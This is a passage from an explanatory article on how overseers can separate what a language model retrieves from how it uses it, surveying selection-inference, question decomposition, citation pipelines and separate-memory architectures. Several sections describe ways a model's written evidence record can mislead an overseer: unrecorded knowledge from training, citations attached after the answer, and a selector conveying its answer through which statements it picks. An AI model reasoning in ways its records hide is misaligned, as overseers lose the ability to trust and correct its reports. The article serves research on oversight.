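# Separating what a language model retrieves from how it uses it

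## What retrieval and use are, and why an overseer would split them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting each piece from the text before it. To answer a question well, the model must retrieve the relevant information and use it correctly. Retrieval brings information into the computation from the text in front of the model, an outside source or the model's own parameters. Use turns the retrieved information into a conclusion by inference, calculation, comparison or summary. An overseer, meaning any person or program that checks the model's work, can judge only the final answer or check retrieval and use separately.

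The line between retrieval and use is blurry. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw it by how much the information changes. Recalling a fact with little or no transformation counts as retrieval, while calculating, comparing or combining facts counts as reasoning, and most tasks fall somewhere on a continuum between them. Even a search takes some reasoning about what to look for, so *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a framework for repairing failed answers, separates searches misdirected by flawed reasoning from sensible searches that didn't find the evidence.

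### Where a model's information comes from

The context is the text a model receives for the current task: the question, any instructions, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. In-weight knowledge is what the model learned in training and can produce without a document. It is stored in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks passages from a collection, by shared keywords or similar meaning, and adds them to the context. RAG does not change the weights, so the model still has everything it learned in training.

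Inside the network, the text becomes a row of tokens (words or parts of words). Each token's position has a list of numbers, called activations, that the network's layers update in turn. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier one, converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, and adds in a blend of the earlier content in those proportions. Some heads, known as retrieval heads, bring facts forward from earlier text in this way. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while the blocks that follow it, called multilayer perceptrons, transform that information and often supply facts from the model's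 weights. Both add their output to the same running total, so a fact from a document and a fact from training can end up at the same position, and the finished answer may not show which of them contributed.

Researchers have three basic tools for looking into this process.

- **Ablation** removes or disables a part of the input or the network, for instance by deleting a paragraph or setting a head's output to zero, to see what changes. If the answer breaks, the part was necessary in that setting; if the answer survives, a backup component may have taken over, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn.
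- **Activation patching** copies activations from one run of the model into another, which changes one feature of the input and holds the rest fixed. Copying from a run on "The Louvre is in" to a run on "The Colosseum is in" reveals which components carry the landmark, because patching those moves the answer from Rome towards Paris.
- **A probe** is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as a date, from the activations. Its success shows that the information is present and leaves open whether the model does anything with it.

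### A warranty question

Suppose a customer-service model has a receipt dated 3 March 2024 and a warranty sheet with a term of two years. A customer asks whether the device is covered on 1 April 2026. In the retrieval step, the model gets the purchase date from the receipt and the term from the warranty sheet. In the use step, it adds two years to the purchase date to get 3 March 2026, and answers no because 1 April is later.

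Either step can fail without the other:

| Retrieval | Use | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Two years from 3 March 2024 ends on 3 March 2026 | No (correct) |
| Right | Wrong | The model has both facts but treats 1 April 2026 as earlier than the expiry date | Yes (wrong) |
| Wrong | Right | The model takes a three-year term from another product's sheet and correctly arrives at March 2027 | Yes (wrong) |
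| Wrong | Wrong | The model takes the three-year term, then miscounts and arrives at March 2026 | No (correct by accident) |

An overseer who sees only the answer cannot tell whether a correct "no" was reached soundly or by luck, or whether fixing a wrong "yes" requires a better search or better arithmetic.

The table leaves out a harder case. The model has both documents in its context but relies instead on something it learned in training, that warranties last one year. It concludes that cover ended in March 2025, answers no, and cites document B. The answer is correct, and the citation passes inspection because document B supports the answer, but the model did not use the two-year term to produce it.

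The retrieval record is whatever shows an overseer what the model retrieved. It can be a search log, a quotation, a citation, or an attribution score, which estimates how much a passage contributed to the answer. An unrecorded input is information that affected the conclusion but is missing from that record. In the hard case, the record lists the receipt and the warranty sheet but not the one-year term, which is an unrecorded input.

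The same flaw would cause an error if the question changed. If the customer had asked about 1 April 2025, the correct answer under the warranty sheet would have been yes, and the model would have refused a valid claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model answers Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that matched. The output is the same either way, so they argue that a test of citation faithfulness (whether the cited source helped cause the statement) needs evidence about the process as well as the citation.

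Ordinary error analysis tends to miss such cases because it starts with wrong answers. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a category called "parametric overreliance", where a response depends on the model's internal knowledge instead of the retrieved passages. This describes the warranty model well, but the paper's procedure assigns its categories to incorrect answers, and the warranty model's answer was correct.

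### Four questions about one fact

People often ask whether a model "used" a document when they could mean any of four things.

*Was the information available?* The two-year term was available, because document B was in the context. An overseer can settle this question by checking the search log or the prompt. For information inside the network, a probe can help.

The model has read the term if the term has moved from its place in document B to the position where the model forms its answer. Attention weights give some evidence of this, though Barez and colleagues note that the weights track causal importance only weakly. Patching gives better evidence.

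Whether the answer depended on document B, the warranty sheet, is a question about what the model would have answered if the document had been different. An overseer could change the term in document B to three years, which should turn the answer into a yes. If the model still answers no, document B did not determine the result. Changing the term to eighteen months would not test this, because the correct answer would still be no. Deleting document B is also a poor test, because a model that had relied on it might then fall back on the one-year term and give the same answer. As Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, the underlying difficulty is that removing a passage from the context does not remove what the model learned in training.

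*Does the answer follow from it?* An overseer can check this using logic, arithmetic and a calendar. In the hard case, the answer does follow from documents A and B, even though the model reached it another way.

*Amnesic Probing (2020)* pointed out early that a network does not necessarily rely on a property just because a probe, or classifier, can extract it. The paper tested whether the model relied on a property by erasing it from the activations and measuring whether the model's predictions got worse.

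*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between available and used information. Each prompt sets one key to "apple" and then another to "banana", with filler text after each, and ends with a request for the first key's value. If V is the correct value, H is the model's internal state just before it answers, and Y is the candidate value it picks, then the available information is I(V; H), the mutual information between V and H, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The used information is I(V; Y). The ratio of used to available information lies between zero and one, because the model computes its choice from H and cannot add information about V that H lacks.

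With 256 tokens of filler, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, recovered the correct value in 74% of the trials where the model had picked a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, restating the correct pairing at intervals near the question raised accuracy from 0 of 400 to 399 of 400. The tasks are artificial and the models small, so the size of the gap may differ in larger systems or with real documents. Still, the result shows that a fact can be in the prompt, and readable from the network's last layer, while the model's answer contradicts it.

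### The argument for splitting, and its two premises

One reason to check the steps separately is that each check is simple. Finding "two years" on the warranty sheet is a lookup, and adding two years to a date is arithmetic. An overseer can do both without already knowing whether the device is covered, and can give them to different checkers. Separate checks also let the overseer find which step went wrong, which matters because errors in retrieval and errors in use need different fixes.

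The split between retrieval failures and failures of use varies a great deal between systems. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested nine memory designs on 1,540 questions about long conversations, using GPT-5-mini throughout. Depending on the design, retrieval failed on 11% to 46% of all questions, while the model failed to use the retrieved material on only 4% to 8%. For the design that stored raw conversation, replacing keyword search with a combined search and a reranking step cut retrieval failures from 35.3% to 11.4%, while failures of use rose slightly, from 5.1% to 6.2%. An engineer with these figures can see that improving the search could prevent more errors than improving how the model uses the results.

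Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found the reverse in small models. Even when given passages guaranteed to contain the answer string, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the exact answer to only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer unaided, or about 21% under looser marking. Better search would do little to help that model. In the *FAIR-RAG* (2025) system, by contrast, retrieval accounted for 32.5% of errors and faulty generation from correct evidence for 31.0%. Most of the rest came from the system's own decision-making modules.

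These labels are less clear-cut than the percentages make them seem. Yuan and colleagues count a failure of use when the model retrieves at least one relevant entry and still answers wrongly. If a model answering a warranty question found the receipt but missed the warranty sheet, its wrong answer would count as a failure of use, even though the problem was retrieval. Pandey's passages can also contain the right string without answering the question.

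Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, come closer to a controlled separation. They gave 14 models the same research-level science questions with different material attached:

| Material given with the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The necessary concepts, listed by experts | 75.4% |
| The relevant documents | 62.9% |
| The relevant documents plus distractors on the same topic | 51.2% |
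| Nothing | 55.9% |

Scores fell 12.5 points when models had to find the concepts in documents, and nearly 12 more when distractors were added. Even with every concept supplied, about a quarter of the answers were wrong, which suggests failures of use. With no material at all (bottom row), the 14 models still answered more than half of the questions correctly, although the designers had kept only questions that a test model failed three times out of three without the concepts. So when an overseer sees one of these models answer correctly with documents attached, the documents may have contributed nothing.

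All of these researchers also knew the correct answers when they sorted the failures. An overseer of a working system usually does not, and has to reason from the retrieval record. In doing so, the overseer assumes that the record includes every input and that the model computed its conclusion from what the record contains.

The premises can fail separately. A model might apply both warranty documents correctly but add a rule from memory that this manufacturer allows two months' grace, which changes the answer to yes. The conclusion depends on the record, but the record omits the rule. Or a model might answer no to nearly every coverage question, whatever the documents contain. Its record could list every fact it took in and still have no bearing on the answer. In the hard case, both premises fail, and an overseer who checks the citation and then the arithmetic will approve each step of a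 calculation the model didn't make.

Developers can separate retrieval from use by having the model write out its evidence before it reasons. This gives the overseer a record anyone can read, but it contains only what the model wrote down. Developers can also build the split into the architecture by keeping facts in a separate store whose lookups can be logged, although the part that reasons has its own weights and may have learned facts too. Or they can leave an ordinary model unchanged and use ablation, patching, probes or attribution scores to work out afterwards what an answer depended on. This kind of analysis can test the second premise directly. Its findings hold for the prompts the researchers tried, and Heimersheim and Nanda caution against extending them to other inputs.

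## Making the model write down its evidence before it reasons

A developer can get a written retrieval record by splitting the model's work into two tasks, choosing the evidence and then drawing a conclusion from it, and saving the text passed from the first to the second. How far an overseer can rely on that text depends mainly on what other information the model is given for the second task.

### Selecting facts, then inferring from them

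At DeepMind, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, tested language models on 50 reasoning tasks and found that the models could usually manage a single inference but struggled to chain several together. Their method therefore takes one small step at a time and splits each step into two calls to the model. It starts with a question q and a context C₀, which is a list of statements. At each step t:

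1. The selection call reads the question and the whole context, and picks a few statements, sₜ.
2. The inference call reads only sₜ and writes one new statement, iₜ, that follows from it.
3. The program adds the new statement to the context, so that Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {iₜ}, and starts again.

After a fixed number of steps, the last inferred statement is the answer. The prompt for the inference call does not include the question. When the researchers let the model generate text freely in the selection call, the output often contained made-up facts, so they had the model score each statement already in the context and selected the one with the highest probability.

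In the warranty example, the selection call first picks the purchase date, 3 March 2024, and the two-year term. The inference call then writes "Cover ends on 3 March 2026." The next step needs the date the customer asked about, which isn't in the inference call's input, so the developer has to add the statement "The customer is asking about 1 April 2026" to the context. The selection call picks that statement and the expiry date, and the inference call infers that the device isn't covered.

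This helps with the hard case, in which the model relied on a one-year term it had learned in training. To use that term here, the model would have to write "Cover ends on 3 March 2025" directly after a statement giving a term of two years, and an overseer could see that the sum is wrong. The steps need to be small as well as separate, because if the developer lets the model go from all three facts to "not covered" in one step, the model can use the one-year term without the overseer noticing and still reach the correct conclusion.

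Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that supplied all the necessary facts. Five came from bAbI, a set of very short stories and puzzles, and five from ProofWriter, a set of artificial facts and rules. With it, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75%, compared with 41.32% using chain of thought, in which it wrote out its reasoning in one go, and 2.94% when it answered directly. A model 40 times larger reached 44.03% with chain of thought. The comparison with direct answering overstates the gain, because the answer had to match the expected text exactly. When the small model only had to choose between listed options, it scored 57.31% without any written reasoning.

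The follow-up paper, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022), defines two conditions for a good reasoning trace. A trace is *connected* if every selected statement comes from the original context or from an earlier inference. It is *valid* if it is connected and each inference follows logically from the statements selected for it. Software can enforce connectedness almost completely, because the selection model outputs only labels such as "sent 3" and code pastes in the corresponding sentences. Whether each inference follows logically still depends on the inference model.

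They also added a "halter", a model that decides after each step whether the question can now be answered, and a scoring model that lets the program explore several traces and keep the best. If the halter never judges the information sufficient, the system returns "Unknown". The prompt for a multiple-choice answer includes the last inference and the options but not the question, which makes it harder for the model to answer from memory.

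On school science questions with distracting facts mixed in, the full system scored 72.9%. A model that used the same halter and search but wrote its proofs freely scored 76.2%, so the restriction lowered the score by about three points. But the unrestricted model made up facts in 40% of those problems, while the restricted one made up none.

Creswell and Shanahan then tested whether the answers depended on the evidence by replacing or removing it. They replaced the context of each science question with one from a different problem. Their system, without the search, answered 9.4% correctly, while a model that wrote a proof and an answer together answered 30.0% correctly. On ProofWriter they removed the facts and left only the rules. The selection system fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mostly because it returned "Unknown". The model that wrote the proof and answer together fell only from about 65%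 to 61%, so its answers barely depended on the facts, even though its proofs had appeared to reason from them.

### Choosing quotations before writing

Longer answers need a record of the evidence for each sentence. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model copy relevant spans from the source documents, group them, and write one sentence from each group. The model chooses the next sentence to maximise p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁:ᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁), where s₁:ᵢ are the sentences so far and Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group of spans. Each sentence cites the spans in its group. A program searches the documents for every span and discards any it can't find.

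For the warranty question, the model would copy "3 March 2024" from the receipt and "two years from purchase" from the warranty sheet, put them in one group, and write that cover ended on 3 March 2026. A reader could then check two short phrases instead of two documents.

Human annotators compared a version that planned and wrote in a single call with a standard method, ALCE, in which the model adds citations to whole documents as it writes:

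| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Text cited per sentence | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | ALCE | 87.6% | 2,153 tokens | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Attribute First | 94.4% | 48 tokens | 35 seconds |
| Summarising | ALCE | 89.3% | 844 tokens | 47 seconds |
| Summarising | Attribute First | 79.9% | 75 tokens | 22 seconds |

Checking took annotators 41% less time for answers and 53% less for summaries, but for summaries the shorter citations supported fewer of the sentences. The study did not measure whether annotators caught more errors, which later studies of human checkers examine.

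This is probably because the writing call receives more than the chosen spans. Its input is the source documents, cut off after the last chosen span, with markers around each span. The markers steer the model towards the chosen text, but it can still use the text around them. Of 109 sentences that annotators judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the span or in an adjacent one. For example, if the line above the warranty term said "batteries: six months", the model could use that line without citing it, leaving an input unrecorded.

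The method also takes several calls, so it is slower and more expensive than writing an answer in one go. *LAQuer* (2025), which presents a method for tracing chosen parts of an answer back to their sources, used it as a baseline and noted that generating the answer takes more tokens but tracing it afterwards costs much less.

### Splitting the question

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) divides the question instead of the documents. In factored decomposition, one model call breaks the question into subquestions. The model answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question or the other subquestions, and the program passes the answers back so later subquestions can build on them. A final call receives the original question and the collected answers.

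The test questions came without documents, so the model drew its subanswers from knowledge stored in its weights. When asked whether one band formed before another, it wrote down a year for each and then compared them. The written subanswers record facts that would not appear in a search log.

A warranty assistant would need the receipt in its context when answering "When did the customer buy the device?" and the warranty sheet when answering "How long is the warranty?" If the developer forgot to include the sheet, the model might answer "one year" from training. That answer would be wrong, but because it would be written down, an overseer could compare it with the sheet.

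The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions to measure faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflected what produced the answer. They cut the reasoning short to see whether the model had already settled on its answer, and planted a mistake in one step to see whether the answer changed. They also added a user remark suggesting a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell. The model never mentioned the remark in its reasoning, so any fall meant that something outside the written steps had influenced the answer.

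| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column separates the effect of writing subquestions from the effect of answering them in separate contexts. Writing subquestions, even in one context, made the answer depend much more on the written steps, but the user's suggestion did more damage than it did with ordinary chain of thought. Separate contexts reduced the suggestion's influence, though accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with chain of thought. Some influence remained, probably in part because the final call reads the original question with the suggestion still in it. With another kind of bias, worked examples whose correct answer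 was always "A", the three methods hardly differed.

### The same split in current systems

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but developers still build systems this way. ArchEHR-QA is a competition to answer patients' questions from their medical notes. *UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Shields-Menard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects sentences from the notes in one step and uses them to write an answer with citations in another. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a four-stage pipeline that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro.

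*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of producing a research report between a planner and a writer. The planner searches the web, stores extracts in a memory bank and builds an outline in which each section cites stored items. The writer fetches only the items cited for the section it is working on, and the program removes them from the context when the section is finished. Finished sections stay in the context without their sources, so a mistake in one can carry over into the next.

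*MegaMem* (2026), a retrieval system for very large collections of text, is stricter about documents. Its answering model sees the question and a limited set of selected passages, but no other source material. Once the answer is fixed, a separate module picks out the documents that support it, which cuts the average list from 5.00 documents to 2.31. Wallat and colleagues classify citations added after the answer as unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model reached it. An overseer has both the short list, which is easier to check, and the full list, which is the only one certain to include every document the answering model could have read.

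### What separate contexts guarantee

Suppose S is the selected text, C the full context, q the question, W the model's weights and a the answer. In Selection-Inference, leaving aside chance variation in the output, each step has the form

S = f(C, q, W) and a = g(S, W).

C doesn't appear in the second formula, so text that the first step left out can affect the answer only by affecting which text the first step chose. This is true however capable the model is, because the second call never receives the missing text. The program must actually withhold that text, because a model told to ignore the rest of a document may still be influenced by it. Most current systems also give the question to the second step, which makes the second formula a = g(S, q, W).

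W appears in the second formula, so the second step can still draw on in-weight knowledge. Creswell and Shanahan's 9.4% with the wrong context may be partly guesswork, but it came from a small model that didn't see the question when it answered. The 14 newer models in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* saw the question and got more than half right without any material. A model that can do that may not use the selected text to reach its answer.

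The second step doesn't always use the evidence selected in the first, and sometimes the selected text keeps the model from using what it learned in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) looked at questions whose context lacked the answer. The model got between 2.2% and 8.7% of them right, depending on the prompt, but 35.4% when it had no context. So an overseer can't assume that the second step used the evidence or will make up for evidence the first step missed.

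Another problem is that the selection step reads everything and may settle the answer before the second step begins. Suppose the warranty sheet also gives registered devices a three-year term, and the receipt shows that this device is registered. The correct answer is now yes. A selection call biased towards "no" could quote the purchase date and the two-year term but leave out both lines about registration. Both quotations would be genuine and the second step would calculate correctly from them, so an overseer who checked the quotations and the arithmetic would approve a wrong answer.

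The model can convey its answer through its choice of which statements to write down, without a secret code. There are 45 ways to pick two statements from a list of ten, and two of those pairs are enough to signal yes or no. To detect this, someone has to read the statements the model left out, which uses up some of the time saved by keeping the record short.

Some developers deliberately put the answer first. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 draft several answers from a medical note, mark the sentences those drafts would need for support as essential, and then write a final answer from the marked sentences. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues argue that relevance is easier to judge once there is a draft answer, and the system came third in the competition at identifying evidence. This method may work well for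 finding the sentences clinicians would choose, but it gives a weaker record of what led to the answer. If a draft came from in-weight knowledge, the later steps find support for it and then derive it again from that support. This is post-rationalization, producing an answer first and then attaching a source that appears to fit.

A selector can also work out what kind of information it needs without first deciding the answer. The prompt in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) tells the model to list the components of an answer, such as a date or a reason, and then find a stored item for each. For the warranty, the list might be a purchase date, a term and any exceptions, and it would be easy to notice if the model had found nothing for the exceptions. But the prompt also tells the model not to show the list, so an overseer wouldn't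 see it.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) repeated factored decomposition on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* and found signs of the selection problem. They used questions that can lead a model to rely on social stereotypes, and looked for details that affected the answer but weren't acknowledged as influences in the explanation. With ordinary prompting, Qwen3.5-27B had 12 of these hidden influences across the test, and decomposition did not reduce the number. The model still reads the whole input when it chooses the subquestions, so a stereotype can affect which ones it asks even when it is kept out of the contexts where they are answered.

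Their alternative changes the input to match the record. The model answers and explains its answer once. A second model then deletes every detail that the explanation did not credit with influencing the answer, and the first model answers the edited input in a new context. For example, the second model would delete a customer's remark "I'm sure it's still covered" if the explanation did not credit it. This halved the hidden influences on Qwen3.5-27B to 6. It did not reduce them on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, because that model credited different details each time it answered. The method also can't delete anything from the model's weights.

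### Choices for someone building one

A short quoted span is quick to read but may leave out the context needed to understand it. "Two years" is useless if the reader can't tell which product it refers to. The contract-reading prompt in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) specifies quotations that are as concise as possible while still making sense alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, varied the size of the citable unit from 1 to 32 sentences in four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. When they compared citations covering similar amounts of text, quality was lowest with units of one or two sentences and peaked at four to eight in 12 of 16 comparisons. Across all citations, moving from single sentences to each model's best size changed answer accuracy by between −2.3% and +4.4%. The best size also depended on the task. For one of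 the models, four-sentence units worked best for questions that combined separate facts, and sixteen-sentence units worked best for summaries of government reports. The models wrote and cited at the same time, so the best size may differ when a model selects its evidence in a separate step.

Software can check a quotation by searching for it in the source, but it can't check a paraphrase this way. A paraphrase also includes some use, because the model has already summarised or interpreted the text before the second step. If the first step changes "two years from delivery" to "two years from purchase", the model can't detect the error in the second. Under the retrieval prompt in *Beyond Context Length* (2026), the model must quote anything that might be relevant, without correcting even a typo, and return an empty list if nothing is. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) builds the answer itself from exact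 quotations, which suits a question about what a paper reports better than one that needs a calculation.

String matching can confirm that a quotation is in the document, but the overseer still has to judge whether it supports the claim attached to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) looked at clinical claims with at least one quotation that had passed the word-for-word check. Under a strict standard, an AI judge found that the quotations supported 36.2% of the claims from GPT-4.1-mini, 62.4% from GPT-5.4-mini and 79.0% from GPT-5-mini. Under a looser standard, the figure was above 87% for all three models.

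**One model or two.** Selection-Inference used the simplest arrangement, one model with two prompts, but different steps can suit different models. Shields-Menard and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters picked out relevant sentences better than one with 70 billion, so selection doesn't always need the largest model. Planning may need a stronger one. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that a 72-billion-parameter model could usually break a question into sensible parts, but that weaker models did so less reliably.

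For an overseer, the stronger argument for using two models is that a single model applies the same knowledge stored in its weights to both steps. If it wrongly learned that warranties last one year, that could affect both which lines it selects and how it reads them. A second model with different training might not have that error, although two models trained on similar text could easily share it.

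## Building models that keep facts in a separate memory

Even with two models, no log shows when either one draws on what it learned in training. Some researchers have tried to fix this by giving the model a separate memory for facts, so that an overseer can log each lookup. The log helps only if a person can read what the model retrieved and the rest of the model hasn't learned the same facts.

### Looking facts up instead of memorising them

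Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models to query a database while generating text. Later work calls these limited memory language models, a better name because the aim is to store fewer facts in the weights.

Each database entry has an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and 15 August 1769. The researchers had GPT-4o mark facts like this in a small set of passages, trained a smaller model to do the same, and ran it over about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This gave them 54.6 million entries, and a training text with a lookup before each marked fact:

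*Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → 15 August 1769] 15 August 1769.*

Ordinary training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Zhao and colleagues left the returned values out of the penalty:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), summed over t ∈ I.

Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and I for the set of all positions except the returned values and the marker that closes a lookup. Training doesn't reward the model for predicting the date in the brackets, so there is little pressure to memorise it. Training does reward it for predicting the date after the brackets, which it can do by copying, and for writing the query, which teaches it when to look something up and what query to use.

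When the finished model writes a query, a program finds the database entry closest in meaning and inserts its value, or "unknown" if nothing is close enough. An overseer can read both the query and the inserted result. For example, if the database held warranty terms, the log might show "this device, warranty term → two years" just before the model gave an expiry date.

The 382-million-parameter model wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the claims had support, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0%. The lookups raised accuracy at completing factual statements from 52.0% to 58.1%. Scores on general language tests stayed about the same.

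In a comparison of models with 355 million parameters, RAG did better than the limited memory model at completing statements (75.8% to 58.7%), possibly because a whole passage covers more than a single entry. The limited memory model did better on biographies (23.9% to 20.1%).

### Readable facts, unreadable queries

Many facts don't fit into an entity, a relation and a value. Even "two years, or three if the customer registers the device" is awkward to store this way. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores short pieces of text, each linked to its source document. The model produces a marker rather than writing out a query. The program then uses the model's activations at that point as the query and compares them with a vector stored for each piece of text.

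On questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, a model with 360 million parameters using this design scored 46.5%, compared with 26.6% for the earlier design and 16.2% for an ordinary model. A variant that wrote its queries as plain questions did worse, and writing them took extra computation.

The overseer loses some information in exchange. The log still shows the returned text and its source, but not what the query was for. If "three years" comes back from another product's sheet, the overseer can see that the document is wrong but can't tell whether the query was for the wrong product or the search failed. Incorrect retrieval caused most of the errors on these questions in a version of the model trained on web text. Missing lookups caused fewer, and the model rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. The low rate of misuse is encouraging, but the retrieved fact was usually the answer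 itself, so the model had to do little more than copy it.

The model also fails to look things up when it should. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. An overseer can at least detect these failures by checking the log for facts that the answer states without a lookup.

Another system, *KARLA* (2026), generates its training examples from an existing knowledge base, whereas the limited memory models build their database from the training text. KARLA's approach would suit a company that already maintains a database of its products' warranty terms.

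### Fetching vectors by recent words

The Chinese developer DeepSeek put a different kind of memory inside the network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, start from the observation that an ordinary model spends several early layers working out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. Their module, Engram, fetches stored vectors for short phrases instead. At each position in the text:

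1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash, converts each of these phrases into row numbers in eight tables.
3. It joins the 16 rows into one vector, e.
4. It computes a gate, α, between 0 and 1, and multiplies the fetched content by α before adding it to the network's running total.

The gate depends on how well the fetched vector fits the context:

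α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d).

In this formula, h is the model's current activation vector, d is its length, W_K is a learned matrix, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The gate should be close to zero if the fetched content doesn't suit the context.

Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with a model without it that had the same total size and used the same computation per token. Engram raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.4% to 60.4%, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%. It made almost no difference on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works (19.2% and 19.4%), so the gains didn't come only from storing more facts. They argue that the lookups free the early layers for other work, and they found that layer 5 of the Engram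 model most resembled layer 12 of the model without it.

Anyone with the text can calculate which rows Engram will fetch, even before the model runs. For the same reason, an overseer would learn nothing from a log of the row numbers that isn't already in the text. The words "year warranty" fetch the same rows whichever product they describe. Each row is a list of numbers, not a readable statement such as "warranties last one year", and unrelated phrases can share a row because there are far more possible phrases than rows.

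The gates are more informative, because they depend on the context. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded them in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model whose Engram tables take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of its stored weights. For the question of who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the gate was between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers" and only 0.035 on "The". The gate for a single row can also vary widely between contexts. For the phrase "a good", the square of the gate was over 50 times greater in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason".

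An overseer could use the gates to see where the memory contributed, but not what it contributed. Chen and colleagues compressed the tables until the model named Ellen Gilchrist as the author of *The Pianoplayers* instead of Anthony Burgess. On ordinary English text, gates computed from tables compressed to about one bit per number had correlations of at least 0.989 with the original gates. A log of the gates would therefore probably look much the same whether the model named the right author or the wrong one.

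### Changing a stored fact

In a limited memory model, a developer can change or remove a fact by editing or deleting its database entry. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the material, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers on that material from those of a model that had never trained on it. The model did as well as before on everything else, while a method that removed the facts by further training reduced the model's general ability. Feldman and colleagues got similar results with their version.

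This was close to a best case, because the researchers assumed that the database held every fact about the invented authors, and training had left those values out of the penalty. In ordinary text, the model that marks the facts will miss some, and deleting a database entry can't remove a fact that the weights learned from an unmarked sentence.

Editing Engram-style tables is harder because the wording determines which rows the model fetches. "Alex's employer" and "the company where Alex works" lead to different rows for the same fact, and many facts share the rows for common phrases. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) generates several wordings of each fact and calculates how the fetched vectors must change for the model to give the new answer for every wording. It then solves for one set of changes to the rows, with a larger penalty for altering rows that many other texts use.

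They tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that has phrase tables but not Engram itself. After 2,000 edits:

| Method | Original wording | New wordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Edit rows for the original wording only | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

The first two columns of figures show how often the model produced the new fact, and the last shows its performance on unrelated questions. About 2% of the new wordings fetched none of the rows edited for that fact, and these accounted for half of the remaining failures on new wordings. EngramEdit makes facts in the memory tables quite easy to change, but a developer can't confirm a change by reading the rows. As with edits to ordinary weights, the developer has to question the model and check its answers.

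### Sorting the weights of an ordinary model

Both kinds of memory require a developer to train a model with the memory in place. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, looked for a separation in an existing model. Their paper, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

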